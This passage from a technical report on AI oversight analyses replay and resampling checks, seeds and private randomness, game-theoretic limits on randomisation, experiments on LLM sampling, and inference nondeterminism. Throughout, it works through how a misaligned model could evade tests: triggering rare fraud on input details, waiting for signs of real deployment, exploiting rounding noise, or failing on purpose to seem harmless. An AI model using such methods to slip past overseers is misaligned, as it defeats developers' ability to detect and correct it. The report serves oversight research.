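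Some tests work even when the overseer cannot hold the draw fixed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes repeated checks for an examinee that cannot tell two inputs apart, such as one that misreads an 8 as a 3. An examiner sends it one worked solution ending in 3 and another ending in 8, and each time asks for a reply with the same final answer as the solution.

If the seed is the same both times, the examinee can't tell the two inputs apart and has the same randomness, so it gives the same reply twice and must fail at least one of the two checks. With a new seed each time, it might pass both by luck. If it answers 3 with probability λ, it answers 8 with probability at most 1 − λ, so its chance of passing both checks is at most λ(1 − λ). This bound is highest, at 25%, when λ is one half, and it is 9% for an examinee that answers 3 nine times out of ten.

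Without a fixed seed, detection still works, but only with some probability. The examinee has at least a 75% chance of failing each round, however it guesses. A model that misbehaves on purpose chooses its own rate of misbehavior, so no such minimum applies.

### When seeing the draw does harm

An overseer who can see every draw can also see draws that ought to stay secret. In the 2023 paper's example, two people could earn 100 each from a joint business. One of them puts his share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. His partner could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, so she doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If she could easily simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money. He would expect this and refuse to start the business, which would leave both worse off.

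With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice would have learned only that Bob picks his password at random. Kovařík and colleagues add such a password to the partial-trust game and also let Bob refuse to deal. If Alice can cheaply learn the odds, the game still has an equilibrium in which both profit, but if she can cheaply learn the draw, Bob almost always refuses to deal.

Language models can have the same problem. If a model makes up a password for a user by ordinary sampling, anyone with the seed and the full conversation can reproduce the password. The developer could avoid this by giving the model a separate random number generator whose output nobody records. But the model could also use that private randomness to decide when to misbehave.

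Seeing the draw can also weaken the overseer's position. In another small game from the 2023 paper, the agent chooses left or right and the overseer chooses up or down. Left is better for the agent whatever the overseer does. Without simulation, the agent therefore goes left and the overseer, expecting this, chooses down, which gives the overseer 2 and the agent 1. If the agent expects the overseer to see its choice and make the best reply, going left still earns it 1. But if it goes right, the overseer's best reply is up, which gives the agent 2 and the overseer 1. So the agent goes right, and the overseer gets 1 instead of 2.

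This happens because the overseer cannot commit to ignoring what she sees. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the ability to simulate never hurts the overseer or helps the agent.

### What a real check would need

In all these games, the check comes before the overseer decides whether to trust the agent. A developer may not need the seed to check a single reply, because it can hold the reply back until somebody has reviewed it. A rehearsal with the real seed is more useful for a long task, where the early steps take effect before the later ones exist. The rehearsal lets the developer see the whole run in a closed environment before allowing the first real step.

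The models also assume that a check takes a known, fixed amount of resources and gives an exact answer. This is fairly realistic for a replay, which takes one extra run plus the time to review it, if the run repeats exactly. It is less realistic for resampling. A hundred resamples of a robot that cooperates 85% of the time give an estimate with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, wider than the gap between the two cutoffs of 83.3% and 88.2%. The trust games therefore make resampling look more useful than it is, and the 2024 paper leaves checks based on repeated sampling to future work.

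The 2023 paper describes mixed-strategy simulation as arguably the more realistic of the two, because an AI might have private randomness. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that someone else controls, but less so when the overseer supplies the seed. The paper also warns that the other party might show the overseer fake source code or change the code after the check. A developer can rule this out for its own model by using the same weights, instructions and tools in both runs.

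The agent must also be unable to tell a check from real use. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained software that detected emissions tests. An exact replay meets this condition because the model receives the same input and the same draws in both runs, so it cannot tell them apart.

But this requires the developer to have the real input in advance. In their 2025 paper on AI testing, Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them several months after a software update. The manufacturer had programmed the delay. Until then, a test that used the current date would have found nothing wrong, however many times somebody repeated it. A developer faces the same difficulty with a model that reacts to the timestamp of a message nobody has sent yet.

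## Whether inputs or short seeds can stand in for private randomness

If a developer can see every draw of a model's sampler, the model might try to act unpredictably without using those draws. It could generate a long series of unpredictable choices from a small secret, or use details of its input to decide when to misbehave. Game theorists and cryptographers have studied both substitutes, starting with how much randomness a player needs.

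### A thousand rounds on a hundred coin flips

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. An opponent can exploit any pattern, so in equilibrium both players flip a fair coin every round. Over n rounds, each player needs n random bits, one for each flip.

In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2018) prove that the n-round game has a γ-equilibrium if and only if both players have (1 − γ)n random bits. A γ-equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium in which neither player could raise its average payoff per round by more than γ by changing strategy.

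With 1,000 rounds and 100 bits, γ is 0.9. Payoffs only run from −1 to 1, so this is barely an equilibrium. In the proof, an opponent who knows the player's strategy takes advantage by listing every sequence of moves that the 100 flips could produce, at most 2^100 of them. Each round, the opponent crosses out the sequences that don't fit the moves so far and bets on the most common next move among those left. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half the remaining sequences, so the opponent can guess wrong at most 100 times. On average it wins at least 0.9 points a round. The player can keep the loss down to 0.9 points a round by using all its flips in the first 100 rounds, after which the opponent wins every time.

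Rare misbehaviour takes much less randomness. The average number of random bits a choice uses is its Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes. A fair coin flip uses one bit. A choice that produces a violation once in 10,000 times uses about 0.0015 bits, so a hundred bits would cover about 68,000 such choices, including about seven violations.

*Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) points out that a player using a mixed strategy must store the odds as well as generate random bits. Odds very slightly off 50:50 use just under one random bit per choice, but they take more space to write down the closer they get to 50:50. In one of the paper's games with eight moves a side, one player's equilibrium probabilities are all multiples of 1/34, while the other player picks each move with probability 1/8. In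 larger games of this kind, the first player's denominator grows exponentially with the number of moves. A strategy that uses few random bits can therefore still be hard to carry out, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models can choose moves with specified probabilities.

### Games that need hardly any coins

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extends the result to every game in which no equilibrium gives a player a higher payoff than the other players could limit that player to. This includes all two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If a player needs at least β bits of randomness for one round, that player needs at least βn bits for n rounds. The result applies to the game between the inspector and the firm with toxic waste. The firm dumps on day one with probability 1/3, which uses about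 0.92 bits, so it would need about 918 bits to play the game a thousand times.

Other games need almost no randomness. Hubáček and colleagues add two moves to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, each gets 3. A player who shows heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, and a player who faces punishment gets at most −3. Suppose both cooperate in every round except the last, when each flips a coin. A player who cheats gains 3 once but then loses at least 3, because the other player punishes for the rest of the game. Neither has a reason to cheat, so one coin flip each is enough even for a million rounds.

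*Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness* (Arthaud, 2023) proves that either a repeated game has equilibria that need only a fixed amount of randomness, however long it lasts, or in every equilibrium at least one player needs an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

In oversight, this suggests that conflict creates the need for private randomness. If a developer and a model both gain from honest work and can both punish a breach, they can safely be predictable. If the model's aims directly oppose the developer's, the model needs new unpredictability for as long as the conflict lasts, although it may need only a little per decision.

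### Stretching a short seed

No real opponent could list 2^100 sequences, since a machine checking a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also study players with limited computing power, whose running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds.

These players can use pseudorandom generators. *Pseudorandomness* (Vadhan, 2012) describes the field as the theory of efficiently generating objects that look random despite using little or no randomness. The earlier toy generator is easy to predict because anyone who knows its formula can compute the next draw from the last one. A cryptographic generator must meet a stricter standard, that no efficient test can tell its output from real coin flips. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator meets this standard exactly when no efficient method can predict its next bit noticeably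 better than by guessing.

With such a generator, a player in a long enough game can use only about √n random bits, or any smaller fixed power of n. The opponent would have to predict the generator's output to do noticeably better than break even.

Budinich and Fortnow show that short seeds are enough against opponents with limited computing power if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that if they don't, then in games of pure conflict that require randomising, an efficient opponent could learn enough about the hidden seed from the moves so far to predict a later move and play the best reply to it.

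These guarantees hold only if the seed is secret. An opponent who has the seed can compute the same bits as the player. A good generator in the sampler therefore hides future draws from users but not from the developer, who has the seed. The model could not get around this by running its own generator, because that generator would also need a seed, which could come only from the model's weights, the sampler's draws or the input. The developer already has the first two, so only the input could supply a secret seed.

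### Private information in place of a coin

People rarely flip coins before making decisions, although game theorists often recommend it. John Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem offers an explanation, which is that a player who follows a fixed rule can look random to everyone else if the rule depends on something only the player knows.

Suppose that dumping on day one costs the firm with the toxic waste a small extra amount e, which varies by truckload and is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Only the firm knows e. Its fixed rule is to dump on day one whenever e is below about −0.033. This happens a third of the time, so to the inspector the firm seems to choose day one at random with those odds. His best odds of watching on day one rise only slightly, from 33.3% to 35.6%. At those odds, the firm does better by dumping on day one than by waiting whenever e is below the cutoff,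 so the rule is also its best reply. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, as the private variations shrink towards zero, the odds produced by fixed rules like this one approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

If the inspector can find out e, he will know when the rule calls for dumping, and the firm will need a coin again. *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* proves that an equilibrium without coins exists in any game with finitely many players and moves, provided that each player observes something suitable in private. No single value of the observation may have a positive probability, and the observation must be independent of the other players' observations and payoffs. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* proves that, under fairly weak conditions on what each player knows, a fixed rule can replace any mixed strategy with little effect on anyone's expected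 payoff.

Differences between inputs undermine the defence of giving every run the same seed. The misaligned AI discussed earlier faces nine tests and one real task, and does best by taking the good action 81% of the time. The developer uses one seed for all ten runs, but the ten messages differ in details unrelated to whether a run is a test. If the AI chooses its action by a rule based on these details, and the rule produces the good action on 81% of messages, the AI's expected payoff is 0.135, the same as with a private coin.

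The developer can respond by reusing the input. If one of the nine tests contains the same message as the real task, the AI cannot pass that test and then take the bad action on the real task. Its expected payoff falls to −0.15, so it would do better to fail the tests and get 0. Reusing the input therefore counters a rule based on inputs, just as reusing the seed counters a coin flip.

### When the overseer sees part of the input

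An overseer may know only part of the input. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, study a game in which one player, Alice, cannot generate her own randomness. A fixed rule determines each of her moves from the previous moves and a random source she observes. Her opponent, Bob, sees part of the same source.

In one version of matching pennies, Alice gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a private fair coin would guarantee her an average of 1/2. If she instead observes one fair random bit each round, and her opponent, Bob, also sees each bit with probability α, the most she can guarantee in the long run is (1 − α)/2 per round. That is 0.25 if half the bits leak, 0.05 if 90% leak and zero if all of them do. It makes no difference whether she knows which bits have leaked. In general, the payoff she can guarantee depends on the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the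 uncertainty left about her source X once Bob has seen his part, Y.

This result favours the overseer if she has the model's whole input, but favours the model if she has only part of it. The support agent's trigger for fraud (milliseconds of 417 and an order number ending in 3) draws on 13.3 bits of uncertainty if those digits are evenly spread. Even if an overseer could predict 99% of that uncertainty, 0.13 bits per message would remain, about 90 times what a one-in-ten-thousand choice uses. This compares only quantities, so it doesn't mean that this particular rule would still work, but it shows why knowing most of an input in advance may not be enough.

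Timing also matters, because Bob sees the leaked bits before he makes his move, whereas a developer who reads the logs a day later can only prevent future frauds.

### Why no fixed rule works on every source

The model cannot control its inputs and may lack information about how they vary, which makes it difficult to use them as a source of randomness. Computer scientists study a similar problem called randomness extraction, the task of turning an uneven source into nearly fair coin flips.

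They measure such sources by min-entropy, which depends on the most likely value. Bun (2022), in *More on extractors, Nisan’s PRG*, a set of lecture notes, defines it as

H∞(X) = min log₂ (1 / Pr[X = x])

where the minimum runs over all values x that the source can produce. To get m perfectly fair bits, a source needs a min-entropy of at least m. If the milliseconds in a timestamp are evenly spread over 1,000 values, their min-entropy is about 10 bits. Suppose, however, that a scheduling program sends half of the messages exactly on the second. The milliseconds then read 000 half the time, and the min-entropy drops to one bit. The Shannon entropy is still about six bits, because it averages over all the values, so it would give too favourable a picture.

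No fixed rule can extract even one fair bit from every source with high min-entropy. Any rule that turns an n-bit input into heads or tails must give the same answer, say heads, for at least half of the 2^n possible inputs. If the real messages all come from that half and are equally likely, their min-entropy is at least n − 1, which is at most one bit short of the maximum, but the rule gives heads every time.

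Computer scientists get around this either by designing rules for sources with a known structure or by using a few pure random bits to choose the rule. The second method doesn't help a model that lacks private randomness.

A model's rule for when to commit fraud is fixed in its weights before the real messages arrive, so patterns in those messages can change how often it commits fraud. If a company starts rounding timestamps to whole seconds, the milliseconds are never 417 and the fraud stops. If another company's order numbers all end in 3, the fraud becomes ten times as common. In the game of nine tests, such errors would reduce the AI's payoff, because it needs to take the good action close to 81% of the time.

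For rare misconduct, this objection is weaker than it looks, because a model can keep its misconduct rare without knowing how the source is structured. When an input has a min-entropy of k bits, no single value has a probability above 2^−k. A model that misbehaves only on one exact value of a source with 14 bits of min-entropy therefore does so at most once in 16,384 messages on average, however uneven the source is. But the model can't be sure of the actual rate, or that the chosen value will ever come up.

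### Which inputs the overseer can run

A rule that depends on the input is a pure strategy, so the model looks random only to someone who doesn't know the input or the rule. The table compares the two models discussed earlier, which each misbehave on one in every 10,000 real messages. One misbehaves because of the sampler's draw, and the other because of a feature of the message. The first two rows cover a message that has already led to misconduct.

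| What the developer runs | The draw decides | The message decides |
|---|---|---|
| The logged message with its old seed | Misconduct returns | Misconduct returns |
| The logged message with a new seed | Misconduct returns once in 10,000 runs | Misconduct returns every time |
| 30,000 messages sampled from real traffic | 95% chance of at least one violation | 95% chance of at least one violation |
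| 30,000 invented messages without the feature | 95% chance of at least one violation | No chance |

A known incident is easier to investigate when misconduct depends on the message rather than the random draw, because the developer needs only the complete message, not the seed. The developer can then rerun edited versions of the message to find which feature matters, search old logs for that feature, and watch for it in new messages. When misconduct depends on the draw, one violation does not help the developer predict which other messages would lead to misconduct.

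The bottom row shows where inputs are more useful than a coin to a misbehaving model. A coin lands heads as often in tests as in real use, but a real message may contain something that never appears in tests, such as proof that the model is in real use, which a misaligned AI could wait for. This advantage disappears if the developer tests on a random sample of real messages and the model cannot tell that it is being tested. The violation rate in tests then matches the rate in use, though the developer still has to estimate a very small rate statistically.

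### How far each side's argument reaches

People who think that inputs can replace private randomness can point out that selecting one case in 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, and an ordinary message may contain far more. A developer can round timestamps and hide order numbers, but she cannot remove the variety in what users write without making the model useless. Those messages also don't exist before release. Having the weights doesn't guarantee that she can find the rule the model uses to select cases. She can run the model on any message she has, but working backwards from misconduct to the messages that cause it may be much harder, just as a one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

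One counterargument is that purification needs private information, and a model's input isn't private because the developer's servers receive each message before the model does. If she can rehearse the run with that message and the real seed before any action takes effect, H(X|Y) is zero and she can predict exactly what the model will do. A rule for acting on inputs is also stored in the weights, so every copy of the model will follow it and every replay can expose it.

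The first argument is stronger for testing before release, when the developer must guess the real inputs, and the second is stronger when she can hold back a single reply or a short action until she has checked it. Long tasks fall in between, because the developer has the opening request in advance but a web page or a customer's answer may arrive only after the agent has acted. She could pause the agent at each new input and rehearse the next step, but each rehearsal would require an extra run and delay the task. Otherwise, if misconduct depends on a late input, she learns of it only after it has happened.

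## Experiments on whether language models can randomise

The arguments so far depend on a model being able to misbehave at whatever rate suits it. To do that, it has to choose suitable odds and then act on them, and it could fail at either step. Economists and computer scientists have tested both abilities, mostly by asking models to play small games or pick numbers at random.

### A game with one tempting prize

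In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) used a variant of matching pennies in which one prize is larger than the rest. The table gives Row's prize and then Column's, in dollars, for one version of the game. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
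| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top only half the time despite its $80 prize, because Column could exploit any other odds. Column adjusts to the prize by playing Left only one time in eight, which makes Top and Bottom each worth $18.75 to Row on average. If the large prize were $20 instead of $80, Column would play Left half the time, and Row's odds would stay the same.

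Foster tested three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models made each decision in a fresh conversation. The prompt described the prizes but did not mention probabilities or tell the model to randomise.

When the models reasoned before answering, all six went after the large prize. At the setting in the table, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, people playing this game made the same mistake, with 96% choosing Top.

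With a $20 prize, Gemma chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had put each action first in half of the prompts, so Gemma played Top exactly half the time, as the equilibrium requires. This made its totals look much better, like those of a fair coin, although anyone who saw the prompt could predict every choice.

The models often worked out the right odds. In every Gemma and Qwen reply in the sample Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

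A player who moves only once loses nothing by picking one action instead of randomising, provided the opponent plays the equilibrium odds. But if thousands of copies of the model all pick the same action, an opponent who notices can exploit the pattern.

### Nine prescribed probabilities

To test whether models can randomise according to probabilities that someone else has chosen, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes. He instructed the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

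When the probabilities were unequal, models that reasoned first almost always chose the likelier letter. Gemma and Qwen each did so in all 3,840 replies, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960. Reasoning first raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

The six models' average errors ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 points. A program that always picked the more likely letter would have an average error of at least 15.4 points on these nine targets, so the models barely mixed their answers. Earlier models did the same. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the given probability was 49%, the models nearly always answered "0". Setting one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to its maximum temperature made essentially no difference.

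Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row while it could see its earlier choices. With a target of 50%, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. But they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so an opponent who noticed this could predict the tenth choice from the first nine. Only about 12 of 48 sequences of fair coin tosses would split evenly.

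*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports the same pattern in ordinary matching pennies. Three larger models came close to a 50:50 split by alternating between the two moves. In some games at temperature zero, the move frequencies matched the equilibrium exactly even though one player won every round.

### What a random-number tool fixes

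Foster then gave the models an optional tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average error on the prescribed probabilities, in percentage points, and what happened when the models had the same tool in the game.

| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Tool use in the game at the larger prizes | Could an opponent profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly always | No clear gain |
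| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | No clear gain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% at the largest prize | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | Yes |

With the tool, all six models followed the prescribed odds about as closely as possible. Because the number of replies was limited, even perfect randomising would show an average error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others.

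In the game, the tool helped only models that used it well. Gemma drew numbers reliably when someone else had set the odds, but hardly ever drew one when it had to choose its own strategy and the prize was large. Nemotron nearly always drew a number, yet its choices as Column stayed far from the equilibrium. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied earlier replies could earn roughly 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff.

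*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested the decision to randomise in isolation. Two players each have seven horses of different speeds and race them one pair at a time, using each horse once. Picking horses at random is a safe strategy because each of the opponent's horses is then equally likely to meet any of the player's, so no order is better for the opponent than another. Before each race, the program offered each model a randomly chosen horse.

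The weaker models among the five mostly did not use the random selection they were offered, even when the prompt said that it was the equilibrium. The stronger models used it more often when given that hint, at least against each other. Against weaker models, they went back to fixed strategies that exploited their opponents' habits, which is good play. The evidence is limited, because each pair played only ten tournaments and the measure would not detect a model that randomised in some other way.

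A tool does not give the model private randomness if the operator runs the tool and can record what it returns. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports an accidental example, in which Gemini models wrote and ran Python code to draw numbers. The draws kept repeating, apparently because the environment started each run with the same seed. Results improved when the prompt told the models to use the current time as a seed, but draws from runs at almost the same moment could still be skewed towards certain numbers.

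### How training makes the odds lopsided

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Much of the difficulty models have with randomising seems to come from the later training.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four further-trained ("aligned") versions, each in two sizes. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while the aligned models strongly favoured 7. In lists of ten numbers, the base models most often produced three repeats, which is also the most common number in truly random lists, while the aligned models most often produced none.

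This made the aligned models easier to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply. The larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, compared with 50 points for the aligned version released by Meta. A perfectly random player would win and lose equally often.

That opponent knew the odds but not the draw. With the seed as well, it could have won every round.

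In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probability that a model gives to each number, which avoids the noise of counting answers. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model was further from uniform, as measured by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance for one small Gemma model rose from 0.135 in the base version to 0.966 in the tuned version, almost the maximum, with nearly all the probability on 17. A common top-p setting typically added only 0.035 to the distance, so most of the bias was already in the model's probabilities.

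*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) followed one model, OLMo 2, through its training. The model's average distance from the requested odds was 0.24 at the base stage and grew at every later stage, reaching 0.44 in the finished model.

They also compared a model's ability to describe a distribution with its ability to sample from it. When asked to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 runs, though it gave the right figures when asked to describe the distribution. Across five such tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for choosing and 0.03 for describing.

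A higher temperature cannot easily fix this. In some of these tasks, the top answer's raw score was 14 points above the runner-up's. At temperature 1, that gives the runner-up odds of less than one in a million. The gap is divided by the temperature, so a 70:30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2.

Broader tests give similar results. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that 10 of 11 models passed none of the statistical tests when each number came from a separate request. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) measured on how many of 448 tasks a statistical test could not distinguish 100 of a model's answers from the correct distribution. The best model achieved this on 33% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%.

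Abaskohi and colleagues report that this score fell from 11.3% to 2.8% in Llama 3.2 1B after instruction tuning, although they write that tuning slightly improved it in three small models, including this one. They also point out that base models sometimes give impossible values, so answers can be evenly spread without being accurate.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that further training on artificial examples made 12 models better at sampling, including from kinds of distribution that the training did not include. A developer therefore should not count on models remaining bad at randomising.

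### When the wording does the mixing

If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, changing the seed rarely changes the answer, but changing the input might. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions in the role of a described person. In 57% of cases, it answered the same question the same way all 50 times.

They then shuffled the answer options, rephrased the question and moved the description of the person. This added about 0.6 bits of unpredictability per answer on average. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.1 bits, and changing spaces and punctuation added almost none. The variety came mainly from meaningful changes to the input, and little of it came from the sampler.

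Models can also make good use of randomness supplied in the prompt. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a choice. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use the number to choose evenly among ten options, although models in the same family could not do so without it. These models could do the arithmetic but lacked a source of randomness.

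This is some evidence that inputs could replace private randomness, as purification theory suggests. But it is evidence only that a model can use a number the researchers had labelled as random. Without such a label, the model would have to find a suitable detail in its input itself.

### Rare actions and willing subjects

Most of these experiments used too few replies to measure rare violations. The lowest target probability in Foster's task was 1%, and a model that never takes the unlikely action misses that target by only one percentage point. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that frontier models can sometimes match very low target rates.

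The tests also gave the models no evident reason to hide anything. Researchers told them what odds to produce or described a game with imaginary prizes. Success shows that a model can randomise when asked, but it is little evidence of whether the model has aims that would lead it to do so unasked. Failure is even harder to interpret, because the model might do better with a different prompt or tool, or might have failed on purpose to seem harmless.

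Foster's game also listed every payoff in the prompt, whereas a model would have to guess them during a real task. Most of the models chose poor odds even with the payoffs listed, so they might also fail at the harder problem, but that can't be inferred from choices between two letters.

### Random text that a model writes for itself

A model without a tool can still write some random-looking text and base its choice on that. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) introduces a prompt that tells a model to do this. The prompt is meant to make models follow requested odds and give more varied answers, for uses such as simulating human behaviour, playing games and writing stories.

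The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each score is 1,000 times the distance between the model's choices and the requested odds, so lower is better. The last column gives an ordinary random number generator's score, which is not zero because each test used only 100 choices.

| Requested odds | Plain prompt | String Seed of Thought | Random number generator |
|---|---|---|---|
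| Two options, equal | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Two options, 30:70 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Three options, equal | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three options, 10:20:70 | 49.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Nine options, one at 36% and the rest at 8% | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

The method also helped in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The model roughly broke even on average when it used the method, and did worse when the prompt only asked for random moves. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often could not carry out the method correctly.

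Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) later found that the strings themselves are far from random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, they asked six models for random strings, and all six favoured some characters. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters, and Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight. They got better results by having the model write two strings and compare them, so that its preferences partly cancelled out.

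These methods change how a model uses randomness, but they don't give it any private randomness. The operator's sampler picks every token of the string, so a replay produces the same string and the same choice. Writing two strings doesn't help, because both come from the same sampler.

Writing a string first does make the draws more useful to the model. If the model answers directly and puts nearly all its probability on one option, almost every seed gives the same result, whereas different seeds can give different strings and therefore different choices.

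A model can write complicated strings without any random draws. Misaki and Akiba set the temperature to zero, so that the sampler always took the most probable token, and had a model write 100 strings in a row. The longer the model reasoned, the harder the strings were to compress, which is a common sign of randomness. The strings still depended only on the weights and the input, so anyone with both could reproduce them without a seed. The remaining difficulty is getting the hardware and software to repeat a run exactly.

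## Measurements of whether a model's run can be repeated exactly

With the same weights, input and seed, a language model should produce the same text every time, but often it doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The temperature was zero, so the sampler made no random draws. If a rehearsal can come out differently from the real run, the developer can't rely on it to learn what the model will sample.

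### Why a fixed seed does not fix the text

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again.

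A model's scores come from a great many sums like this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics chip (GPU) that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives the same result to the last bit. But the order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in batches of varying size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in its batch, the software splits it between two processors to save time and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor adds whole rows from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d.

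According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of differences between repeated runs is variation in batch size, the number of requests processed together. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's finding that this variation also affects models running on chips other than GPUs. A user can therefore send the same prompt twice and get different answers because the number of requests from other users changed in between.

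The rounding differences are usually too small to change a token, but one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches, and compared 512 tokens of output from each. The first few hundred tokens were typically the same, and some replies matched throughout. After the first difference, most replies differed again almost immediately, because the model computes each new token from the text so far.

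Yuan and colleagues show that the top two candidates for a decisive word can be almost equally likely. At one point in an answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" was ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64%. They found that near-ties are common in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

Yuan and colleagues measured the resulting variation by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, the figures were under 2 points and about 210 tokens. Switching from 16-bit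 to 32-bit arithmetic removed the variation on this test and left a little on others. To save memory, they suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and doing only the calculations in 32.

The same noise affects draws from a seeded sampler. In the earlier example, the harmless token covered the range from 0 to 0.98 and the draw was 0.985. A shift in the scores as large as the one between "know" and "have" would move the boundary to at most about 0.982, so the sampler would still pick the harmful token. If the draw had been 0.981, it might have picked the harmless one. The greater risk to a replay is that an earlier token changes and the model never reaches the decisive step.

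Rounding noise could also give a model a source of randomness that the developer did not intend. When two tokens are nearly tied, the other requests in the batch can determine, through rounding, which one is chosen, and a log of the prompt and seed would not show why. To exploit this, a model would have to create near-ties on purpose. A server that always adds numbers in the same order removes this source of randomness.

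### Fixing the order of addition

Handling one request at a time would keep the order of addition the same, but it would make a service far too slow. The usual remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, a small program that runs on the chip and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of these kernels in September 2025. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that they produced the same answer on every run, but that a task took 42 seconds instead of 26.

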